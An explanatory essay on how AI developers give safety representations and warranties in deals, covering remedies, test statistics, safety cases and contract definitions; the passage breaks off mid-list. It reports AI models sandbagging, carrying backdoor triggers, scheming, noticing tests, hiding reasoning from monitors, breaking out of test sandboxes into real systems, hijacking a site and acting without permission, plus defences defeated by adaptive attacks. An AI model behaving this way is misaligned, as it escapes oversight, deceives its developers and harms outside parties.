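# Safety Representations and Warranties in AI Deals

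## Safety statements in AI deals and the contracts that carry them

A representation is a statement of past or present fact that one party makes to induce another to sign a contract. A warranty is a contractual promise that a stated fact is or will be true, with a remedy if it is not. Companies have long given both about their accounts, lawsuits and compliance with the law. An AI developer may also have to give safety representations (the term covers warranties too) about how its models behave, how it tested them and how it manages their risks. It may be asked for them when it sells itself, borrows money or rents computing power.

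The example lab, an invented company, trains a language model and tells the public that the model refuses requests for help making biological weapons. A technology group wants to buy the lab, a bank is considering lending to it, and a compute supplier (a company that rents out the chips and data centres developers use to train and run models) is about to lease it capacity. All three ask the lab to put its claim about biological weapons in writing.

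The buyer, the bank and the supplier have different reasons to care about safety. The buyer is paying for an asset, and a model that gives out weapons advice may need retraining or may have to come off the market. The bank wants repayment. When CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, borrowed $8.5 billion in March 2026, its lenders took the chips and a customer's contract as security, according to Bloomberg Law's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). Lenders with that kind of security care about a safety failure mostly because of its effect on the cash available to repay them. The supplier wants to avoid blame if somebody misuses a model on its machines, and to avoid interruptions to its business. Lawyers at Mayer Brown warn in Mondaq's *Portability Of AI Compute Infrastructure In AI Acquisitions* that losing a compute contract can leave an acquirer without the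 infrastructure that justified the price. If the supplier ended its contract over a false safety statement, the buyer and the bank would suffer too.

### One sentence, five legal forms

A lab can put a safety statement into a contract in several ways, and the form determines what the recipient can do if something goes wrong. The example wording below is invented.

| Form | What the example lab signs | What the recipient can do if it fails |
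|---|---|---|
| Representation | "The Model refuses requests for help in making biological weapons," stated as a present fact | Claim damages for misrepresentation, or ask a court to undo the contract (rescission) |
| Warranty | The same words, as a promise that they are true | Claim damages for breach of contract |
| Covenant | "The Lab shall keep the Model's refusal safeguards in place" | Claim damages or seek a court order; under many loans, demand early repayment; under many compute leases, suspend or terminate |
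| Condition | "The Buyer need not close unless the Model refuses such requests on the closing date" | Refuse to close, or refuse to lend |
| Indemnity | "The Sellers shall reimburse the Buyer for losses from use of the Model to make a biological weapon" | Recover the defined loss, even if every statement was true |

The difference between the top two rows matters most when the lab was honestly mistaken. *Eliminating the Phrase Represents and Warrants from Contracts* (Adams, 2015) summarises American law as requiring, for a misrepresentation claim, a material falsehood that was told fraudulently or in some cases negligently, and on which the recipient justifiably relied. A warranty claim needs none of that. If the lab's engineers sincerely and carefully believed that the model refused, the buyer would probably lose on misrepresentation and win on warranty.

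American drafters usually use both "represents" and "warrants". Adams found both words in all but one of 106 purchase agreements. American courts mostly attach no weight to the choice of verb, whereas English courts accept that "represents" can lead to misrepresentation remedies and "warrants" to contract remedies. Adams thinks the verbs are a poor way to signal remedies in either country, and recommends writing "states" and then spelling out the remedies. This seems right for safety statements, because the recipient learns more from the remedies clause than from the verb.

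The same words can also have very different effects depending on whether they create a covenant or a condition. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018) quotes an earlier ruling about a settlement that called for a press release. If the release was a condition, the other side could walk away without it, whereas a covenant would let them sue but ordinarily still require them to complete the deal. A buyer who wants to be able to walk away from a lab whose model fails therefore needs a condition, though one who wants the lab at a lower price may do better with a warranty.

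Once the buyer owns the lab, any claim against the lab would be against the buyer's own subsidiary, so the former shareholders have to cover losses from false statements. In the 2018 sale of Dura Medic, a healthcare company that billed the American public insurer Medicare, the company made the statements and its 39 selling stockholders owed the indemnity.

The same sale led to a ruling on promises about the future. The company's accounts assumed that 25.7% of billings would be collected in cash, but the true rate was 22.5%. In 2025 the Delaware Court of Chancery held that the sellers had not breached their statements about the accounts, because the figure was an estimate and the buyers had not shown that the sellers disbelieved it. The buyers could have bargained for a warranty of the actual rate but had not. The court quoted Justice Holmes, who wrote that "a man may bind himself at law that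 any future event shall happen", including rain. So the example lab could lawfully warrant that its model will never help anyone make a weapon, even though it cannot ensure this, and would in effect be insuring the buyer against that risk.

### From test report to claim

The lab's safety statement starts as a line in a test report. Suppose the safety staff gave the model 2,000 dangerous requests and it refused 1,988 of them. This test samples only one version of the model under particular settings, which limits what it can support. All three recipients want a statement that the model refuses these requests, but that is false on the lab's own figures, because the model did not refuse 12 of them.

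The buyer may not find this out before signing unless it asks the right questions. In *Akorn*, the German healthcare group Fresenius had agreed to buy Akorn, an American drug maker that held internal audit reports on its data integrity problems. Akorn did not hand them over, and argued in court that Fresenius had never requested them. A Fresenius witness regretted not having asked. The example lab's buyer should ask for the full test reports, including failures.

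The omission did not defeat Fresenius's case. The Delaware Court of Chancery treated the written statements as a way of allocating risk. A buyer who obtains one has less need to check every detail, because it can hold the seller responsible if the statement is false. The court also noted that buyers often want a specific statement because their own enquiries have raised a concern. The example lab's buyer therefore drafts an unqualified statement about biological weapons, and the lab's lawyers respond with qualifiers, such as "to the Company's knowledge", and a disclosure schedule, an annex that lists the exceptions.

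If the lab lists the twelve failures in the schedule, its statement becomes true and the buyer has no claim over them. Sellers are therefore tempted to list too much. Hanson, Hahn and colleagues, lawyers at White & Case writing for buyers of AI businesses, warn that broad or vague disclosures about a company's use of AI "may effectively negate" the statements the buyer negotiated. Dura Medic's sellers instead listed too little, naming one Medicare audit in the schedule to their statement on legal compliance and leaving out three others. Two days after closing, the new chief executive learned that one of the omitted audits was still running and could, at worst, have ended the company's right to bill Medicare.

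The contract allocates risk at signing, but the buyer may not take over for weeks or months. Covenants govern what the lab does in the meantime. *M&A in the AI Era* (Barlow, Kumayama et al., 2024) suggests barring a target from materially changing its training data or compliance policies without the buyer's consent. The bring-down requires the lab's statements to be true again at closing. If, a week after signing, an outsider publishes a way to bypass the model's refusals, the lab has not broken a covenant, but its statement may no longer be true.

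Usually the falsehood must also be serious. In *Akorn*, the statements had to be true at signing and at closing, except for inaccuracies that would not reasonably be expected to cause a material adverse effect, meaning a defined, serious harm to the company (Kilpatrick Townsend, *DE Chancery Court Finds Material Adverse Effect Allowed Fresenius to Terminate Merger*, 2018). The court gave the example of a seller that states it complies with the law except for problems costing less than $10 million. If a $15 million problem comes to light, the statement is false and the buyer may use its rights, whatever it had suspected beforehand. Akorn's own witnesses thought its problems would take about three years to repair, and the court found them serious enough for Fresenius to terminate. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision that December in a three-page order (vLex). In the example lab's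 case, twelve bad answers, or even a public trick, might never do that much harm to the business, so the buyer might not be able to terminate.

After closing, the buyer's remaining protection is a claim for money, which it can bring only during the statement's survival period. The statements did not survive closing at all in 41% of the deals in the American Bar Association's 2025 study of private acquisitions, up from 30% in the previous study, according to Mondaq. Barlow and colleagues suggest that buyers treat some AI statements as a separate class with longer survival periods and higher caps on liability.

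Claims are slow, and a buyer must prove its loss as well as the false statement. Dura Medic's buyers closed in June 2018, sent a claim notice for $16,585,605 in March 2019, sued that June, and got their ruling in February 2025. They proved one breach, the sellers' failure to disclose that two important customers were ending or cutting back their business. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Case Applying Indemnification Materiality Scrape Creates Risks for the Unwary* (2026) describes another Delaware dispute, in which the buyer easily proved that a statement was false but the court declined to award damages because of what the buyer had offered to support them. Loss seems especially hard to prove for safety statements. If the model would have helped a weapon-maker but nobody asked it to, the buyer must show some other loss, perhaps the cost of retraining or a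 lower value for the lab.

Loans and compute leases continue after signing. A borrower typically repeats its statements each time it draws money, and a false one can be an event of default, which lets the lender stop lending or demand early repayment. A compute supplier has less need for damages if it can cut off access.

### How safety statements differ from other AI clauses

Most AI clauses in deals cover matters other than safety. Barlow and colleagues (June 2024) described buyers who were "beginning to require" statements written for AI. Their leading example was a promise that the target had trained its model only on data it had permission to use. Ip and Smith (2025), in *M&A transactions involving AI companies*, list more topics: ownership of models and datasets, rights in training data, privacy, open-source licences, bias, accuracy, explainability and governance. The last few come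 closest to safety. A statement that the lab documents its testing and maintains human oversight is a safety representation, but it covers procedure. Neither list includes a statement that a model will not help someone cause mass harm.

Statements about data and ownership are also easier to give than statements about safety. A lawyer can usually work out from the documents and the law whether the lab holds a licence, but whether the model refuses harmful requests depends on what millions of users will type into it.

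Sources differ on when AI-specific statements became common in deals. Bloomberg Law's *Where AI Deal Terms Are Emerging in M&A Agreements* (2024) counted 73 clauses mentioning artificial intelligence in publicly filed deals by late July 2024, up from the mid-50s in each of the three preceding years. But a clause can mention AI without promising anything about it. Hanson and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 400 public purchase agreements in the software industry and found AI-specific definitions or statements in only 10. They thought this partly reasonable, since ordinary clauses on intellectual property and technology already cover many of the same issues. *Acquisition Agreements* (2025), a DealLawyers.com blog post from September 2025, relayed the law firm Wachtell's view that a trend towards specific AI statements had begun. Miller (2026), in *How the Current AI Investment Boom Is Reshaping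 Commercial Contracts*, wrote that businesses were "increasingly" including them.

Lawyers were widely recommending AI statements by 2025. In May 2026, however, Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters’ Radar* (2026) searched more than 670 filed technology service and development agreements signed since the start of 2023 and found that AI-specific terms were still rare. Sellers also seem to be backing away from promises about cybersecurity. The share of private deals with no cybersecurity statement rose from 5% in 2024 to 22% in the next year's sample, according to Fasken's *Private M&A Deal Trends to Watch* (2026), which names fast-moving AI as one possible reason.

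### What the public can see

Part of that mismatch may come from the sample. The American Bar Association's study uses only publicly available agreements. The 2025 edition covers 139 of them, according to Goulston & Storrs' *2025 ABA Private Target M&A Deal Points Study*. SRS Acquiom's *SRSA 2025 Deal Terms Study* (2025) draws on more than 2,200 private acquisitions, worth $505 billion, that the firm worked on. The parties never publicly reported the vast majority of these deals. Law firms also see private contracts, but they publish partly to win clients (the memorandum by Barlow and colleagues carries an advertising notice), and a clause in a law firm's article is a recommendation, not evidence that anyone signed it.

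Even a filed contract may be missing terms. CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026) opens with a notice that the company has removed confidential terms it considers immaterial and competitively harmful to publish. For compute leases, the public often has only a summary. Willison (2026) quotes the passage in SpaceX's share prospectus on its agreements to supply computing power to the AI developer Anthropic. The price is $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side can leave on 90 days' notice. The passage does not mention whether Anthropic had to state anything about its models. SpaceX may not have needed to ask for much, since it can leave on such short notice.

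## What safety tests allow a company to promise

If a compute supplier asked an AI developer for a safety statement, the answer could range from "we tested our models" to "our models are safe". The developer can prove the first statement from its own files, but it is doubtful that anyone can prove the second.

### Five kinds of claim

Suppose the example lab retrains the model after its twelve failures and tests it on 3,000 new requests for help with biological weapons. This time the model refuses all of them. The table lists five claims the lab might now make, from easiest to hardest to support.

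| Kind of claim | What the example lab might sign | What the lab needs in order to know it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Process | "In March the Lab put 3,000 requests for help in making biological weapons to the Model, by the method in Annex A." | Dated test records |
| Result | "The Model refused all 3,000 requests." | The same records, and a rule for what counts as a refusal |
| History | "Since its release, the Model has not helped any user to make a biological weapon." | Complete records of use, and a reliable way of spotting failures in them |
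| Performance | "The Model will comply with fewer than one in 1,000 such requests." | A test that resembles future use, and a reason to think that neither the model nor its users will change |
| Outcome | "The Model is safe." | All of the above for every kind of harm, and an agreed meaning of "safe" |

The lab can sign the process and result claims without much worry, since both describe what its own staff did and recorded. But the recipient may learn very little from them, even if they are true. A model can get a perfect score because it is safe or because the test was easy. Tests also become less informative as models improve. In August 2026 Anthropic was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).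 A developer in that position could truthfully warrant every score, and the buyer would learn little about how much more capable the new model was than the old one.

A warranty about past failures is only as reliable as the lab's ability to notice them. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's Claude models rate the safety of each conversation right after replying. Since June 2026, the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. If a company in that position had warranted in May that nobody was misusing its models at scale, it could have been in breach despite being sincere and careful.

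The parties may also disagree about what counts as an "incident". In July 2026 Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models could reach the internet because an outside contractor's test environment was misconfigured, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A seller might argue that a mishap in testing is not an incident involving its product, but the owner of the computer would probably disagree. California, which is suing OpenAI, counts 80 incidents that it says showed a "loss of control", including a breach of the AI company Hugging Face, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A contract can define which failures count as incidents, but the definition only helps with failures that somebody noticed.

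In practice, buyers' requests fit the upper rows of the table. An article in the National Law Review on companies that put AI into robots, vehicles and medical devices lists safety testing evidence, model-release procedures and records of past incidents and near misses. Lawyers also discuss performance claims. Offit Kurman's *AI Reps & Warranties* (2025) includes accuracy ranges among the technical representations that complex AI deals now need, but the law firm warns that traditional performance warranties are hard to enforce when nobody can explain how a model reached its output.

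The claims that outsiders are now checking at OpenAI mix several kinds. In November 2026 the company signed agreements with four assessors, one of which, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the four claims on Apollo's list. One, that strong testing does not elicit subversion, is a result claim. Another, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, is a history claim. A third, that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable, is a performance claim about OpenAI's monitoring. The remaining claim, that training did not reward subversion, is about cause and effect, and test logs alone could not establish it.

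Apollo also relies partly on OpenAI's statements. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish the finding independently. A buyer with a few weeks to review documents is in a weaker position than Apollo, which will have six people inside OpenAI for four months.

### The arithmetic of a clean test

Moving from the result claim to the performance claim takes some statistics. Write *p* for the chance that the model complies with a dangerous request picked at random. If the attempts are independent, the chance of 3,000 refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)^3000. The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The lab wants the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

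(1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%

When a large number of test attempts produces no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of attempts. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

A bound of 0.1% allows up to 10,000 failures over 10 million similar requests. The true rate may be far lower, perhaps even zero, but the lab cannot tell from this test. To promise at most one failure in a million with the same confidence, it would need about three million clean attempts. Its earlier test, with 12 failures in 2,000 attempts, supports a bound of only about 1%, so the new test lets the lab promise a rate roughly ten times lower.

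The "95%" describes the method's reliability over many such tests, so a company that warranted the upper bound each time would give a false warranty no more than about one time in twenty. That may be tolerable for a supplier with hundreds of customers. The lab's shareholders will probably sell the company only once, so a low error rate over many deals reassures them less.

The word "similar" matters to both sides because the 10 million are all dangerous requests. If one message in 10,000 asks for help with biological weapons, the lab would have to handle 100 billion messages to receive 10 million such requests. A seller who warrants a failure rate should make sure the contract specifies which requests count, and a buyer who wants to know how many failures to expect needs to know how often people make those requests.

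Test attempts can also easily fail to be independent. Suppose the lab wrote 300 questions and put each to the model ten times. Answers to the same question tend to be similar, so the test may give little more information than 300 attempts would. In the worst case the bound is 3/300, or 1%, and the lab would lack the evidence to support a warranty of 0.1%.

### Attackers who adapt

Even if calculated correctly, the bound applies only to requests drawn at random from the same pool as the 3,000 test requests. Someone who wants a weapon does not choose requests at random. They revise the request after each refusal, and when they find a trick that works, they keep using it and perhaps post it online.

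If 1% of the next 10 million requests (100,000) use a published trick that works half the time, the model will fail 50,000 times, five times what the bound allows, even if it refuses everything else. The test was accurate for the requests it sampled, but the lab wrote them before anyone had invented the trick.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attempts to trick language models into misbehaving. Most of the defences' developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The researchers attacked each defence with methods tuned to it, including automated search and human effort, and got through most of them more than 90% of the time. A warranty based on one of the original figures would have been accurate only for the attacks in the original test.

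Developers can test their safeguards against adaptive attackers. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways past the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and hundreds of people have taken part. In October 2026 the company reported that it had met its goal of building an internal method at least as good at finding these weaknesses as all the participants together. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describe a comparison between an automated system and the bounty programmes it ran from April 20 to September 11. Such testing gives much better evidence than a fixed list of questions. But when Anthropic set the goal, it noted that it may in future need to stop attackers, such as state-sponsored teams, who are more sophisticated than these methods can simulate.

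A lab can warrant how many people it had try to break its own model, for how long, with what access, and what they found. It has no comparable basis for warranting a number that covers everyone who will ever try. Anyone who wants such a number is asking the lab to insure against attacks that other people may devise, and the lab should charge for that insurance.

### Other ways a clean test can mislead

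Attackers complicate tests of how a model responds to bad requests. Tests of the model itself have other problems, some of which would remain even if every user were honest.

**Hidden ability.** A lab may wish to state that its model lacks the knowledge to give a weapon-maker any help. A poor score shows this only if the testers drew out everything the model could do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), one team trained five models, some of which deliberately did badly under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify which ones. Clever prompting did not dependably recover the hidden ability. Further training did, even with one correct example of the task, although it sometimes raised the honest models' scores too. The recipient of a low score should therefore ask whether the lab tried training the model on the task. If it did, the lab can sign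 a statement that says so and gives the score afterwards, because this is a process and result claim.

Models sometimes notice that they are being tested, and their scores may then not carry over to ordinary use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) recounts how OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to scheme, meaning not to secretly pursue aims against their developer's wishes. The training cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. However, the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself lowered the rate, so some of the improvement may exist only in tests.

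Awareness of being tested does not always make models look better than they are, so the parties cannot simply mark every score down. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a study in which models that reasoned a lot about what a test was measuring respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. If that holds up, it favours relative statements. "Version 4 fails this test less often than version 3" seems better supported than "version 4 fails 0.1% of the time", and it might satisfy a lender who mainly wants to know that the borrower's models are not getting worse.

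A language model can answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When the researchers required consistently right answers across repeated tries and across the variants, the same five averaged 85.8%, and the weakest of the 12 models the paper highlights scored 18.6%. A seller could accurately put either set of figures in a contract.

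That study used only questions that at least one of five models had already gotten wrong, so the gap on everyday tasks is probably smaller. Most of the errors also came from reading images, which has little to do with refusing dangerous requests. The lesson for a safety statement is that the contract needs to specify the scoring rule. If the lab asked each question once and the buyer's expert asks it ten times and counts any failure, they will get different results from the same model.

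A model may behave well except in situations that the testers did not think of. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure computer code only when a particular marker appeared in the request. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions when the marker was present and seemed normal otherwise. Testing without the marker would have missed the problem, however many requests the lab tried.

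Better access to a model helps testers find hidden problems. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a secret aim into a model and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had the model's internal parameters and its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only use the model as a customer would, and failed. A buyer negotiating over access to a lab's model could fairly cite this experiment, although the teams knew there was something to look for.

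Reading a model's written reasoning used to be one of the more promising ways to catch hidden behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic has grown more concerned about relying on it because newer models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at such unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Anthropic also runs monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly, but Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. A developer could truthfully warrant that it runs such monitors, but a warranty that its model has no hidden aims would go well beyond what its own specialists believe they can show.

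**Changes after the test.** A test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which had nothing to do with ethics or violence. On a set of selected questions, the altered model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original gave none. An acquirer that adapts the lab's model to its own products may accidentally cause a similar change. The sellers will then say, perhaps correctly, that the model did not have this problem when they sold it.

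Updates by the developer carry the same risk. In 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest with users about what it had done than its predecessor, and more inclined to press ahead without permission, according to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI caught this because it ran the tests again. A warranty about "the Company's models" would extend last year's results to next year's product, so the contract should name the version and specify who pays for the retest.

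### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965, and British law requires a safety case for offshore oil and gas installations. The author of a safety case starts with a claim about the whole system, lists the ways the system could cause harm, and explains for each one what reduces the risk and what evidence shows that it works. Some risk always remains, and a named person has to decide whether to accept it.

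Feakins and colleagues sketch how this would work for weapons knowledge. A model picks up some of this knowledge from its training data, which is too large to clean completely, so the developer trains the model to refuse. Because that training is imperfect, the developer adds another round that teaches the model to reason about its safety rules, and then considers the remaining risk. In the example lab's safety case, the 3,000 clean attempts would be one piece of evidence, alongside the filters on the model's answers and the monitoring of accounts. The lab would also have to write down its assumptions, for instance that attackers are no more skilled than its own testers. This list may be the most useful part of the document for a recipient.

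OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety cases as one of the company's new processes. OpenAI says a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Several layers of protection back each other up. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on isolating the model from the internet because it cannot yet fully rely on the model's alignment to prevent harm. It tests the isolation by having its strongest models continually try to break out.

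Two months earlier, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues are more critical of the field as a whole, arguing that most AI safety cases start too late, with a finished model and a set of tests. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, and that test flights are only one part of the argument. Without that design history, a safety case can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made.

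The hardest part of a safety case for a developer to warrant in a deal is its conclusion that the system is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" as interchangeable with "does not pose unacceptable risk", which leaves open who has to find the risk acceptable. Under the principle that British regulators use, a company must reduce risk until any further step would cost grossly more than it gained. A bank that lends to the company has no part in that judgement and may disagree with it.

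A further problem is that the conclusions are graded by likelihood. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, on a chain of claims. One is that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Four narrower claims support it, two graded "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Whether they justify "very unlikely" depends on how independent the four lines of evidence are, and experts could reasonably disagree about that. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the evaluator METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic acknowledges that models may notice tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities may change suddenly as they grow.

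If the example lab warranted that a catastrophe was "very unlikely", neither a catastrophe nor its absence would prove whether the statement was true. A court would have to judge the quality of the lab's argument with hindsight. It might well treat the statement as an honest estimate, as in the Dura Medic case, and reject the claim. The lab could instead give an indemnity against catastrophe, but that does not need a safety case.

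The lab can much more comfortably warrant how it prepared the safety case. It could sign something like this: "The Lab prepared the Safety Case by the procedure in Annex B. The Safety Case describes every test of the Model's biological capabilities that the Lab ran, including failed tests. The Lab's safety committee reviewed it before release and accepted its conclusion." A recipient could check each sentence against documents, and would have a claim under the second if the lab had left out an embarrassing result. The lab should avoid a vaguer promise, such as "the Lab used a sound method", because the disagreement over Anthropic's report suggests that experts would also disagree about whether a method was sound.

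A middle course seems more valuable than either. A safety case rests on factual premises, and the recipient can ask for a warranty of each one. A warranty could state, for example, that training runs have no live internet access, or that a monitor covers every internal use of a model with tools. If one of these premises turns out to be false, the recipient must still prove its loss, but it does not have to show that the whole system was unsafe. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) shows why it helps to choose premises with care. Anthropic found that its evidence gave strong reassurance about harms that would need a model to act reliably and undetected over a long period, but less about harm from a single action. A recipient worried about a single harmful action should ask for warranties about the controls that would stop it.

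### Error rates in other industries

Companies routinely sell uncertain technology under warranty. Cloud providers, for example, commonly promise that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of outage in a 30-day month, and give the customer a credit if they miss the target. They can do this without predicting individual outages because they measure past availability, promise somewhat less than they usually achieve, and limit what they pay if they fall short.

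Safety-critical industries do something similar for failures that can kill, using safety integrity levels, which set how reliable a protective function must be given the harm it is meant to prevent. At the third of the four levels in the general international standard, a function that runs continuously must fail dangerously less than once in 10 million hours. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the AI industry could use similar standards, which they compare with the capability thresholds that developers already set for themselves.

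The analogy is good up to a point. By the rule of three, showing a rate of one failure in 10 million hours through testing alone would take 30 million hours without a failure, or more than 3,000 years. Manufacturers instead rely on known failure rates for each component, duplicates of the important ones, and strict design rules. AI developers have no failure rates for the components of a neural network. Feakins and colleagues favour borrowing from safety engineering, but expect many of its quantitative methods to work poorly on systems this complex and unpredictable.

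Unlike a valve, an AI model also faces attackers who study it. Both parties notice an outage, but a bad answer may come to light months later or never. The average failure rate is also a poor guide to extreme harms, because one useful answer about a virus may do more harm than ten thousand wrong answers about cooking.

Error rates work better for ordinary failures. Zhang and colleagues report that on Claude Fable 5 their self-assessment method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considers potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. A supplier of monitoring software could turn figures like these into a specification, since both sides could run the test and agree on the result. The customer would need to understand that the method is judged against another AI system, so a harmful conversation that both miss does not count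 against the supplier. It would also need to understand that wrongly flagging 1% of 10 million harmless conversations produces 100,000 false alarms.

The example lab could use the same approach. It might promise that one named version of its model, unaltered, will refuse at least 99.8% of 3,000 new requests, which allows six failures. An outside tester would draw the requests from the same pool as before and score the responses by a rule in the contract. If the true failure rate equals the lab's 0.1% upper bound, the lab should expect about three failures, with about a 3% chance of more than six. The lab can price this risk, and some insurers sell cover for performance guarantees of this general type.

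## Definitions, qualifiers and disclosure schedules

A promise that a model will refuse 99.8% of a defined set of requests is about as exact as a safety statement can get. The buyer's lawyers may start with something much less exact, such as "The Company's AI systems are safe", where "the Company" is the example lab. No careful seller would sign this, because the seller would have to pay if any system the lab has built caused any kind of harm. The wording is also risky for the buyer, because a court might treat "safe" as an opinion and award nothing. The lab's lawyers therefore redraft the sentence in steps, and almost every step moves some risk from the seller to the buyer.

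### Which system

"AI systems" needs a definition, and some common ones are far too broad. In 2024 the National Venture Capital Association, an American trade body, added statements about "Generative AI Tools" to the template contracts that many start-up investors use. The term covers technology "capable of automatically producing various types of content" from a user's prompts, and the same wording appears in company contracts collected in Law Insider's *Generative AI Clause Samples*, a page in a contract clause database. Mayer Brown's *AI-Specific Representations In Tech M&A* (2024) notes that ordinary email software can draft messages, suggest wording and offer replies, so a company that uses it has arguably created all its emails with generative AI. The law firm also counts software that sorts mail into tabs, which is a stretch because sorting produces no content, but the drafting features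 clearly fit the definition. If a lab used this definition in a safety statement, the statement would also cover its email provider's software.

Statutory definitions can be just as wide. Under California's 2025 law on advanced AI, an "artificial intelligence model" is, roughly, a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. A spam filter would qualify. The Canadian law firm Torys suggests, in *Acquiring AI* (2025), that the parties first ask which kinds or uses of AI the buyer is worried about. Here it is one language model, so the lab's lawyers write:

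> Model 4.2, running with the Safeguards, is safe.

An annex identifies Model 4.2 by the digital fingerprint of its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the weights file, and it changes if anyone alters a single weight. Developers often compress a model to cut running costs, and the compressed copy has a different fingerprint, so the annex should list the fingerprint of every version in service. A product name would be much less precise. For example, OpenAI hopes to build later models on the same base as the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, so "the Astra model" could refer to any of them.

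The annex also lists the Safeguards, meaning account monitoring and the filters on requests and answers. The buyer now bears the risk of everything outside the definition, including older versions, the lab's unreleased research models, and Model 4.2 whenever someone runs it without the filters.

A representation about a released model and its safeguards would have stayed true when OpenAI models broke out of a security test and into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The models were running without the usual guardrails because OpenAI had meant them to stay in an isolated test area, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal research model carried out most of the breach. Small differences in wording can determine whether a clause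 covers such a model. Some clauses in Law Insider's collection cover tools that the company developed for use in its "Offerings", which would leave out a research model, while another adds "testing and development", which arguably brings it in.

The buyer can ask for two definitions. A narrow one, limited to the product, suits representations about how the product performs, because the lab tested that product. For representations about past problems, the buyer should want a broader term, "Company Model", that covers any model the lab has trained, whether or not it was released or had safeguards.

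### Which test

The lab still cannot sign a sentence containing the word "safe", because tests cannot show that a model is safe. Its lawyers replace the word with a test and a date:

> On March 20, 2026, the Company completed the test described in Annex B. Model 4.2, running with the Safeguards, refused all 3,000 requests in that test.

The seller now bears only the risk that its own records are wrong, while the buyer bears the risk that the test missed something or that attackers have since found new methods. If the parties sign in December, the test result will be almost nine months old, so the buyer may want the lab to repeat the test shortly before signing.

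If the representation names a test, the seller can also choose the one with the best result. The lab might have run five tests in March and put only that one in the annex. The buyer should add a second sentence: "The Company has run no other test of how Model 4.2 responds to such requests, except those listed in Annex B."

The contracts in Law Insider's collection are much vaguer about testing. Several state that the company developed its AI in line with "industry best practices", including "regular testing and validation for accuracy and reliability". A company that tested its model every month and got terrible scores could argue that it had complied. Torys advises against relying on industry standards that are disputed and prefers statements written for the particular sector. For a model that might help with weapons, such a statement would need to name the test.

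### What counts as an incident

If the lab won't promise how its model will behave, the buyer can at least ask what has already gone wrong. Its lawyers propose a second statement:

> No Safety Incident has occurred.

If a contract doesn't define an incident, the seller decides what to leave out. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki site that spring, and that OpenAI officials knew and chose not to disclose it. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI later said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. A seller could use the same reasoning to keep a similar episode out of a sale contract.

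California's law offers a ready-made term, "critical safety incident". The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, covers four kinds of event:

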